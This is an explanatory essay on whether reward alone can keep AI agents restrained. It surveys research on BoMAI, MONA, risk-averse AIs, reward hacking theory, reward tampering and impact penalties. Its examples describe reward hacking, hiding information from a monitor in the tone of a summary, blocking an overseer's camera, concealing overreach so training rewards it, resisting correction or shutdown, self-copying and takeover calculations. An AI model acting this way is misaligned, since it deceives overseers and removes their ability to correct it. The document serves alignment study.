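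*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the power-seeking theorems to quantilisers, but its quantiliser draws from a distribution where every option is equally likely. In the earlier example of one shutdown outcome and three others, such an agent avoids shutdown three times in four, just as a maximiser does. If the trusted distribution came from people who accept shutdown 97% of the time, a quantiliser choosing from the best half would resist at most 6% of the time. So the theorem doesn't count against quantilising over cautious human behaviour, but it shows that the caution comes from the distribution.

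### How BoMAI ignores the world outside

BoMAI, the agent in a sealed room, counts reward only until the end of the current episode instead of using a discount factor. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent in this position "properly unambitious", meaning that power outside the room would in fact be useless to it. But BoMAI acts on its beliefs about how the world works, which it has to learn. Like the agent with the magic box, it can't be sure what its reward is. The reward could be the number the operator types or the number the computer stores, and both hypotheses fit all its experience as long as nobody has ever altered the memory. If BoMAI believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into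 leaving the room and then starting a process that would alter a memory cell.

More evidence won't settle the matter, so Cohen and colleagues bias BoMAI towards the harmless hypothesis from the start. BoMAI considers many world-models, programs that predict the next observation and reward. Each program can use only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, during an episode, but has unlimited memory between episodes. Its initial weight includes a factor of βˡ (β to the power ℓ), where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, needing 20 more cells makes this factor 10²⁰ times smaller.

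A program in which outside events affect the current episode's rewards has to compute those events before the rewards, which should take extra memory. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can compute outside events later. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable program and plans using only that one.

The proof that this works rests on three assumptions:

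- BoMAI's hypotheses include the true one. The same must hold for its hypotheses about a human mentor, who sometimes chooses actions on its behalf so that it can learn.
- Any sufficiently accurate program in which outside events affect the current rewards needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Given these assumptions, a severe enough memory penalty can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless programs as close to 1 as one wants. This is what "asymptotically unambitious" means. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, so its lack of ambition isn't merely a result of incompetence.

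The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes this takes. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument for the period before that. They argue that the mentor can teach BoMAI early on that opening the door ends its rewards, and they expect BoMAI to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build as specified, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. The safety result depends mainly on the second assumption. To support it, Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks and found that those for larger environments used more memory. This fits the general idea, but comparing those programs is very different from comparing two models of the entire world that differ over one memory cell.

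BoMAI's indifference to the outside world is also a drawback, because BoMAI could threaten the operator with a disaster unless he gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call the disaster off. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he left. They worry less about convincing but wrong answers, since operators can discover those mistakes and try again.

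### Short-sighted training with long-sighted approval

An agent that ignores everything after the current episode is of little use for long projects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to combine a short horizon with foresight in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA uses only the immediate reward, but includes in it an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. A system can therefore learn long plans, provided each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

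The aim was to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action helps a later one score well in a way the designers did not intend. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It could earn up to 1 point for valid, correct tests and up to 1 point for code that passed them. It got no reward for testing thoroughly. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The resulting systems got more reward than the MONA systems, but their code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, since the researchers first told the model it was a bad programmer to give training something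 to improve.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

Over five runs, the systems trained in the ordinary way scored higher than they could have without using nationality, yet they almost never incurred a penalty. They had learned to hide information about nationality in the tone of the summary. One described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these systems did much worse. The MONA systems scored about as high as they could without using nationality, and changing it did not affect their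 performance.

In the third setting, which involved tampering, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a block goes in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can get both blocks into the hole, which increases its total reward if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one block and finished. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it still worked well over a range of horizons without blocking the camera.

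The results depended on where the approval came from. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make after reading the summary. The hidden signals came back, because a summary that leaked the nationality led to better decisions and so earned more approval. Overseers therefore have to judge whether a plan looks good without seeing how it turns out.

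This makes MONA less capable as well as safer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that baffled experts, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think the danger doesn't yet justify the loss of capability.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. An agent could also gain reward by misleading the overseer about its current action. MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacking, but a system might still have long-term aims from elsewhere, such as earlier training. The experiments with language models had only two steps per episode, so they are weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do over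 thousands of steps.

### Diminishing returns instead of a cap

An AI could value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, without any point at which it stops gaining. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from a research group, proposes training AIs to be like this, whatever else they turn out to want. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The proposed ideal is a utility function of this form, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly the returns diminish:

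u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

With α at 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $500 has 0.993, and all the wealth in the universe has just under 1. In effect, this is a cap that the AI approaches gradually.

If this AI had an even chance of seizing the universe and would end up with nothing if it failed, rebellion would be worth 0.5 to it. If it thought there was a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it, an offer of about $394 would be enough to make cooperation more attractive. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe. (How developers might make and keep such promises is a separate matter.)

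The payment needed falls quickly as the AI becomes more confident that it will be paid. At a 60% chance of payment, about $180 would be enough. At 49%, no amount would be enough, because cooperation could never be worth more than 0.49. So when the stakes are very high, this AI compares probabilities much like the agent that wants only a 1. Forethought accepts that the proposal wouldn't restrain an AI that was nearly certain to win, but hopes developers could use it on less powerful systems first.

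α only needs to be roughly right. If it is much too high, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. If α is 0.000001, the offer would have to be about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable if the system did very valuable work.

Making the AI risk-averse about a score that developers control would be cheaper. Forethought advises against this because the AI might also value something else, such as paperclips, in proportion to its quantity. The AI would then have a reason to rebel even if it had little to gain from a higher score. This is a serious problem for capped rewards in general, because a cap restrains a trained system only if the system wants nothing besides the reward.

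A reader's comment in Forethought's newsletter suggests that diminishing returns are also needed to stop an AI from using up the world's resources to check that it has finished its task. Diminishing returns would help if the AI wanted to keep the resources that checking uses up. But a wealthy AI with diminishing returns would gain very little from more wealth, so it might be willing to spend most of what it has on checks.

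Developers can train an AI only on small gambles, but safety depends on how it responds to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution would carry over from small gambles to enormous ones in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to make risk-averse choices when the stakes were low, then gave it choices with astronomically high stakes, in which one option was to cooperate safely.

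The untrained model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time. This rose to around 70% after training on examples of good answers, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity instead of training it. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models, but they conclude that the caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. An AI with a 70% chance of cooperating at each of ten separate opportunities to rebel would cooperate all ten times in only about 3% of cases. The models were also answering written questions, and their answers may not predict what a model would do if it really could take over.

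### What the reward itself contributes

Designers can produce some of these effects just by changing the numbers they send. They can send nothing higher than 1, imitate a discount factor of 0.9 by making each reward 10% smaller than the last, or imitate the end of an episode by sending 0s from then on. An agent that cannot tamper would respond to these numbers as it would to a real cap or horizon.

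An agent that could seize the reward channel would behave differently, because it could send itself rewards above 1, stop them from shrinking, and keep them coming after the episode was supposed to end. To restrain that agent, the designers have to build the cap or the horizon into the way it values rewards, so that changing the signal can't remove it. By the definition used here, such a cap or horizon is a built-in constraint.

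Satisficing and quantilisation are more clearly constraints, since they change how the agent chooses between plans. Besides its sealed room and short episodes, BoMAI has a memory penalty that constrains its beliefs by making it favour some explanations of its reward over others. Risk aversion is harder to classify. Reward might well produce it, but only if developers decided to reward cautious choices. The restraint would then come from what the AI had learned to value, and the AI would no longer be a pure reward maximiser.

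The systems that cheated received the same rewards as those trained with MONA, including the approval. They differed only in that their training also took later rewards into account, so the reward alone does not explain the good behaviour of the MONA systems.

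## Could a reward be designed so that restraint scores highest?

A cap or a short horizon restrains the button agent by changing how it values rewards. Designers could instead leave it a plain maximiser and change what it is rewarded for. If leaving people in control had a higher return than any other policy, reward alone would be enough to make the agent do so.

Designing such a reward is hard, even when restraint just means doing nothing. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for each step on which it does nothing. Like the button agent, it would still have a reason to give up some reward at first to build defences, and only then sit still. The designers could prevent this by giving the point only if the agent has *never* done anything. It would then lose all future reward if it acted even once, so doing nothing would be the best policy for as long as it couldn't tamper with the reward signal.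 But an agent that does nothing is useless, so the difficulty is to design a reward that encourages useful work and still makes overreaching a losing policy.

### What "reward is enough" means

The slogan "reward is enough" comes from the title of a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh and colleagues, which is about intelligence rather than safety. They propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, and bluff other squirrels about the hiding places, so it doesn't need a separate goal for each ability.

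One of their examples does involve a kind of restraint. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, received no reward until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Among other things, it learned to play safe when it was ahead. A narrow win earned the same reward as a crushing one, so more territory was useful only if it made the win more certain. Reward produced this moderation only because the reward had a maximum and the game had an end, and the moderation served to secure the win rather than to spare the opponent.

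In another example from Silver and colleagues, the reward has no maximum. An agent gets 1 point each time it collects a round pebble. To do this well, it may need to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent technologies, or build a corporation. They use the example to argue that maximizing even an innocuous reward could require general intelligence. It also illustrates Omohundro's argument well, because the agent could end up with quarries, employees and capital although it is rewarded only for collecting pebbles.

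They add that many different rewards would probably lead to similar abilities. If so, an agent's intelligence is very weak evidence that its designers chose a good reward.

"Reward is Enough" makes its most relevant claim about restraint in passing, when it says that designers can in principle get any behaviour by choosing a reward for it. The paper treats this as easy and presents its own hypothesis as much stronger, but choosing the reward is the hard part of making an AI safe.

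A published response, *Scalar reward is not enough*, objects to using a single number (a scalar) as the reward, which lets the agent trade one thing for another. If the agent loses 1,000 points for wrecking a beach, it will wreck any beach that yields 1,001 more pebbles than it could otherwise collect. With a vector reward, which keeps separate scores for pebbles and damage, designers could require damage to stay below a limit however many pebbles are at stake, though that limit would be an extra rule about how to use the scores.

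### A reward that people can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a way to keep a reward in line with what people want. They expect future AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions rather than from human writing. At present, a human expert often scores an AI's answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded rewards", which measure consequences. For example, an AI that suggests cake recipes would be rewarded according to whether people enjoyed the cake.

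They acknowledge that an agent pursuing a single measurement, such as profit, wouldn't reliably do what its users wanted. Their suggested remedy has two levels:

- At the lower level, the agent maximises a combination of measurements. If the user asks it to improve their fitness, the combination might include heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked.
- At the upper level, a neural network chooses the combination. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the weights to increase that satisfaction.

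On a podcast, Silver applied this idea to the AI that covers the world in paperclips. If its overall goal were to support human well-being, it would switch to a different combination once people showed distress at the number of paperclips. He didn't claim to have the answers and said the idea needed an enormous amount of research. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports two more reasons for optimism. Agents operating in the real world could learn to recognise unintended consequences, and slow processes such as medical studies would hold back reckless progress.

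This scheme is attractive because designers needn't foresee every form of overreach. If the button agent bought a power station and people objected, its reward would fall, and buying another would look less worthwhile. But the correction comes after the mistake, so it works only if people are still able to object.

Silver and Sutton also want agents that pursue goals over months or years and accept short-term losses for long-term success. A longer horizon makes agents more useful but removes the restraint that a short one provides.

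### Gaming the adjustable reward

Steven Byrnes, whose reward-button proposal came up earlier, works on the safety of this kind of AI. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning, but argues that their plan would produce an AI that didn't care whether people lived or died and cooperated only while that benefited it.

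In his first example, the fitness goal, the AI could score well by forcing the user to exercise forever and stopping them from switching it off. If a wearable tracker counted the steps, the AI could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the user wanted to learn Spanish over five years, the AI could make copies of itself to earn or steal money that might be useful for hiring tutors or bribing the examiner.

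He thinks user feedback doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can force people to give good feedback or change them so that they show fewer signs of distress. Choosing between many reward functions doesn't help either if all of them are dangerous. He imagines a network that sets the weights on 100 measurements, and he calls the result "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

These examples show that particular rewards would fail if the agent were capable enough, but they don't prove that every reward would. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists, because he regards the human brain as a reinforcement learner and some very capable people are also kind. But he says that nobody knows how the relevant part of the brain's reward function works, and that nobody has a plan that gives strong reason to expect a safe result. In *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay from later the same year, he adds that designers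 write reward functions in code, not natural language, so they can't just write "don't overreach". The code could include a second learning system that works out what counts as overreach, as Silver and Sutton's network might, but Byrnes thinks the agent would still game the reward in a different way.

Even a reward that favoured restraint might fail to teach it. Many reinforcement learners judge plans with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow, and the estimate can be wrong. If an agent wrongly expected a high reward for copying itself to another computer, the low reward afterwards would correct the estimate, but by then the copy would already have escaped.

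Sutton, who replied to Byrnes on X, has said elsewhere that we should change the world AIs live in rather than the AIs. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, his reason is that AIs raised where cooperation isn't rational won't cooperate. With the earlier figures, the button agent would attempt a takeover if its chance of success was above 9%. If people made its position more secure by cutting the hazard of honest work from 0.001 to 0.0002, honest work would be worth 4,500 points instead of 900, and the threshold would rise to 45%.

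That is an improvement, but an agent with a 60% chance of success would still try. Byrnes warns against assuming that an agent which benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the other 5%. He thinks most people would, because they value fitting in for its own sake, but a reward maximiser doesn't value it that way.

### When gaming is impossible

Is there any reward that an agent couldn't game? Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), answer a precise version of this question. They compare a true reward function, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is what the agent receives. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. The pair of functions is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

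J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

An agent could then increase its own reward by switching from π to π′ while making things worse for the designers. If no two policies satisfy both conditions, the pair of reward functions is *unhackable*, and increasing the proxy reward can never reduce the true reward.

One example is a robot that cleans some of the three rooms in a house. Each clean room is worth a certain number of points to the owner, but the robot may receive a different number for cleaning it.

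| Worth to the owner (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Robot's reward | Hackable? | Comparison that causes the trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The robot prefers the attic alone (1 point against 0) to the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth 2 to the owner against 1 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The robot prefers the attic and bedroom (2 points against 1) to the kitchen, which is worth 3 to the owner against 2.5 |

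So designers can sometimes leave out a room or ignore small differences in value, but it's hard to tell in advance how much they can leave out. The robot's reward is the same in the last two rows, but changing the value of one room makes it hackable.

The safe rows are safe only if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, which a stochastic policy need not do. In the first row, suppose the robot cleans the whole house with probability λ and otherwise does nothing. On average, this is worth 3λ to the owner and gives the robot a reward of 2λ. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and gives the robot no reward. If λ is 1/6, the random policy is worth 1/2 to the owner and gives the robot 1/3, so the robot prefers it even though the owner would rather have the kitchen cleaned every time.

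The same argument applies far more generally. If a pair of reward functions is unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixtures of these two policies form a scale from 0 to 1, and each function matches every other policy to the point on the scale with the same return. The owner's function puts cleaning the kitchen at 1/3, because 3λ is 1 there, and the robot's puts it at 0. If the two functions put a policy at different points, they rank it in opposite orders against any mixture between those points, so the pair is hackable. Both functions in an unhackable pair must therefore match each policy to the same point, which means they rank all policies identically.

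That leaves two kinds of unhackable proxy. One ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, so the designers have to get every comparison right. The other gives every policy the same return, so the agent can maximise it safely but learns nothing from it.

This proof uses policies that toss a coin once and stick to the result. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument for policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Their result holds for any set of these policies that contains a small region in which one can change all the probabilities slightly without leaving the set. The set of nearly optimal policies contains such a region, and so does the set of policies that almost never act at random. Assuming that the agent will perform well or be almost predictable therefore doesn't avoid the result.

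In a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true function gradually towards one that reverses the ranking of two policies. Just before the ranking reverses, the two policies tie, and the function at that point is a safe proxy if the route was chosen carefully. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form a finite set, which is why the cleaning robot had some safe proxies before it could choose actions at random.

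A safe proxy may still leave little room for simplification. Skalse and colleagues analyzed an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, and reward functions can produce 12 of those rankings. In each of the 12, designers can treat only one particular pair of policies as equal without making all four equal.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. Under it, a dishwashing reward is hackable because it doesn't favour solving climate change, although a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. A hackable proxy also doesn't guarantee hacking, which depends on the policies that training finds. In experiments they cite, hacking occurred in 5 of 9 settings. They leave it to later work to measure how likely an agent is to find a harmful policy.

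The theorem rules out a reward that describes a narrow task, leaves out everything else people care about, and is still safe under unlimited optimisation. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the available policies, limit the optimisation, or use a method that doesn't maximise reward.

### Does punishing overreach teach restraint?

Designers who can't write a perfect reward might settle for taking points away whenever they catch the agent overreaching. Suppose overreaching gains the agent g points if nobody notices and loses it P points if somebody does. With a chance c of getting caught, it pays when

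c < g/(g + P)

If overreaching gains an agent 10 points when undetected and loses it 90 when caught, a reward maximiser will overreach whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 990 lowers that threshold to 1%. Larger penalties therefore deter the agent, but they also give it more reason to avoid detection.

Repeated punishment can remove a trained system's clumsy overreach and leave the well-hidden kind, a problem the researcher Ajeya Cotra described in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Training makes the bad behaviour that developers catch and punish less likely, but overreach that nobody notices keeps its high score.

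The invented figures below show how this could happen. Work done within the limits scores 1 point, and overreach that goes unnoticed scores 1.5.

| Way of working | Chance of getting caught | Average score if getting caught scores 0 | Average score if getting caught scores −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within the limits | None | 1 | 1 |
| Overreaches openly | 90% | 0.15 | −8.85 |
| Hides it fairly well | 5% | 1.43 | 0.93 |
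| Hides it very well | 1% | 1.49 | 1.39 |

The mild punishment eliminates open overreach, but both hidden kinds still score higher than restraint. With the harsher punishment, restraint scores higher than overreach that is hidden fairly well, but not overreach that is hidden very well. For restraint to score higher than that too, the score for getting caught would have to be below about −48. If the system learned to reduce its chance of getting caught to 1 in 1,000, that score would have to be below about −498.

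The ratchet works only if developers rely mainly on rewarding and punishing what they see, without countermeasures aimed at hidden misbehaviour, and if the system understands its situation well enough to predict what they will notice. Their mistakes also have to be regular enough that deceiving them sometimes scores better than honesty. Finally, the system has to try hidden forms of overreach during training, since training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs. If it tries only open overreach, early punishment might teach it to stay within the limits everywhere.

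Which lesson a system learns is therefore partly an empirical question. In the comments on his post, Byrnes says that a system that can learn that correct answers are good can also learn, in the same way, that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. Developers usually train an AI, look for faults and change the reward, then repeat the cycle. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but to fail once an AI can plan around the possibility that its programmers will switch it off or edit it. He also expects developers to use the same cycle to suppress any warning signs and congratulate themselves on having solved the problem.

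A reader replied that the problem might hold back dangerous AI as well. If systems learned to write papers that looked good but were wrong, they would be of little use for research, and companies would have to solve the problem before going further. Byrnes thinks companies could easily avoid this in most commercial work by withholding the reward until the results are clear. An owner could ask an AI to make a billion dollars and press its reward button only after checking the bank account and waiting a while. The delay raises the chance of catching a fake, so companies would be under less pressure to solve the underlying problem. But it works only where people can eventually recognise success, and only until the AI can take control of the button.

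### Judging the future by today's reward

A different approach is to ensure that the agent can't gain by changing the rules. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, uses a small grid world with one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. At each step, the agent receives 1 point for every diamond in the goal area and loses 1 for every rock there. Without changing the rules, the most it can earn is 1 point per step, by pushing in the diamond and leaving the rocks alone.

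Suppose it can also edit the program that computes the reward, so that each rock adds a point instead of subtracting one. If it can then push everything into the goal area, it gets 4 points per step, so a plain reward maximiser makes the edit.

Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent uses its current reward function to score every future state it considers. That function gives a goal area with one diamond and three rocks a score of −2, so the agent rates editing the function as a bad plan. The method generalises Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, which used its current reward box to evaluate its plans.

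Everitt and colleagues analyse such designs using diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. Tampering can be an instrumental goal only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the tampering, to the reward it maximises. If a design removes every such path, the agent has no motive to tamper, however capable it becomes. The diagrams can prove that a motive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another.

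The method can make the agent resist correction. Suppose the designers realise they wanted rocks all along and plan to change the function tomorrow. Today's function scores a goal area full of rocks at −3, so an agent that foresees the change has a reason to block it. Designers can avoid this by having the agent plan as though it will always act on today's function. It then has nothing to gain by blocking the change, but it may plan badly, since it could start projects it will later abandon.

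The method also doesn't stop the agent from feeding false inputs to an unchanged reward function, as with the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of tampering that needs its own design principle, and they argue that the two principles together can remove the agent's incentive for both kinds.

None of this limits the resources the agent seeks, either. Like Omohundro's chess machine, it could refuse to tamper and still seek more, such as land to search for other diamonds.

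### Charging for power

Attainable utility preservation is aimed more directly at that appetite. Turner introduces the method in the same thesis that extends his power-seeking results. The designers pick several other goals, known as auxiliary goals, and penalise any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them:

penalty = λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the return it could expect if it did nothing at that step instead. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

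Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the agent could earn 10 points on each after doing nothing. If it bought a power station, it could earn 14, 12 and 10, an average change of 2. The station would also add 3 points to its ordinary reward. The penalty is the average change multiplied by λ, so the agent buys the station if λ is 1 and the penalty is 2, but not if λ is 2 and the penalty is 4.

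The penalty applies to losses of ability as well as gains, which discourages the agent from breaking things that could be useful for other purposes. It can also discourage the agent from resisting shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve any of the auxiliary goals, so disabling the switch greatly changes its ability to achieve them and incurs a large penalty.

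The auxiliary goals don't have to represent what people value. In Turner's experiments, even randomly generated goals led to cautious behaviour, probably because power is useful for so many purposes that almost any set of goals can be used to detect it. The experiments used simple grid worlds and more complex simulations based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The results show that a penalty can produce restraint in a learning system, though in worlds far simpler than ours.

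The size of the penalty is hard to set. Suppose answering an email earns 1 point and changes the agent's abilities by 0.1 on average. With λ at 2, the penalty is 0.2 and the agent answers the email. With λ at 20, the penalty is 2 and the agent does nothing. But λ may need to be large to prevent a takeover. A takeover that was certain to succeed would raise the button agent's expected total from 900 to 10,000 points, so the agent would take over if the penalty were anything below 9,100.

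The penalty also applies only when the agent gains power. After a takeover, the agent would stay just as powerful if it did nothing, so it receives no penalty for keeping that power. If it also controls the signal that delivers the penalty, it can cancel all later penalties. Judging plans by today's reward function would remove the benefit of cancelling them, so the penalty works better when combined with this method.

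Delegation is a further problem. The agent could build a second machine that guarded the button and ignored all other instructions. That machine might be dangerous to everyone else, but the penalty would be small if it barely changed the agent's own ability to achieve the auxiliary goals.

### Is a penalty still reward alone?

A reward maximiser treats a penalty like any other part of its reward, so one could say that an agent restrained by penalties is restrained by reward alone. Silver and colleagues use the word "reward" about this broadly. They say one signal can combine several objectives, allow for attitudes to risk and include human feedback. If reward is defined this way, it can produce restraint on its own, because designers can put the restraint into the signal.

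But whether an agent has a built-in constraint depends on what designers have added to the plain instruction to maximise reward. Suppose the pebble collector loses 5,000 points for each beach it strips, and so leaves the beaches alone. If the designers remove the penalty and keep rewarding it for pebbles, it strips them. The agent maximises reward equally well in both cases, so the penalty must be what protects the beaches. A penalty that designers include to limit an agent is a built-in constraint on its objective, and so is user feedback meant to hold the agent back. Current-reward-function optimisation is a clearer case, because it changes how the agent evaluates plans.

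Part of the disagreement is thus about what counts as "reward". Two people could agree about how the pebble collector would behave, with and without the penalty, and disagree only about whether to call it safe through reward alone. The wording still matters in practice, because a developer who hears that reward alone kept the beaches safe might build a collector that is rewarded only for pebbles. Silver and Byrnes could use "reward" in the same way and still disagree about whether people's distress signals would restrain a very capable agent, which is a question of fact.

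## What do AI systems trained on reward want and do?

The discussion so far assumes that the button agent wants reward, but training may produce a system that wants something else. If so, we can't rely on reward to satisfy it and make it stop, but we also needn't fear that it would build a fortress around its button. It might still be dangerous for other reasons.

### Reward as a chisel

Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that reward usually shapes a system without becoming its goal. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A person would pass this test if they always chose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over eating pizza without the pleasure.

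The argument starts with how reward works. When someone bites into pizza and the taste triggers reward in the brain, a process called credit assignment picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite and makes them more likely in similar situations. These might include "the pizza shop is nearby" and "if the slice is near my mouth, take a bite". The thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" becomes more likely only if the person was already thinking it. Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves habits of thought into the agent, and those habits needn't refer to reward.

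He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", to remove the word's pleasant associations. Suppose an AI that was rewarded for putting trash away works out that a button delivers its reward. It can predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to press it again, but nothing in its past training makes that attractive.

One objection is that training should produce systems that want reward, because it selects those that earn a lot of it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours a desire for red objects as much as a desire for reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce people who care about that above all else.

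Another objection comes from theorems showing that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner thinks the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. If they did, and a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, you would eventually travel there and take it. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so real agents leave most actions untried, possibly including pressing their own reward button.

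Turner's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He later added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of having it plan with a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, and he expects advanced agents to have some weaker interest in reward, as people do. He also quotes the researcher Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of its reward button, if only to prevent anyone from using it to change the AI's values. The trash-collecting AI could therefore guard its button as a reward maximiser would, but to protect its interest in trash.

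### Why some systems might want reward after all

The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and held that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. The clearest candidates are agents that predict how much reward each plan will bring and choose the plan with the highest prediction. These agents aim at predicted reward because their designers built them to do so.

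Cohen's example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another suggests another way an agent could come to pursue reward. Habits from one game may be useless in the next, but a high score counts as success in all of them. Turner similarly grants that if an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens its specialized skills only in its own setting.

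A language model has read about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, whereas people come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Turner has since accepted that this weakens one of his arguments, because thoughts about reward may be present from the start and training could then strengthen them. He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't turn a system into a reward-seeker.

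In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more general account called the behavioral selection model. In this model, a motive survives training if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen that motive. Wanting reward meets this condition, as does a collection of habits that score well. An unrelated long-term goal can also meet it if the system behaves well during training in order to pursue that goal later.

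Whether an AI learns to want reward can depend heavily on its training tasks. In an invented example, a robot gets 1 point per episode if its camera records a clean room. In 999 episodes out of 1,000, the only way to earn the point is to clean the room. In the other episode, the room can't be cleaned, but the robot can earn the point by holding a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera. A robot that wants reward averages 1 point, and a robot that wants clean rooms averages 0.999. That difference is so small that it might matter less than which motive the robot happened to develop first.

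If the photograph is the only way to earn the point in one episode out of ten, a robot that uses it when necessary averages 1 and a robot that only does the task properly averages 0.9, so training favours the trick much more strongly. But a robot with a simple habit of looking for tricks would also average 1. Training on tasks that a system can cheat on therefore selects against wanting only to do the task properly, without showing which of the remaining motives the system has.

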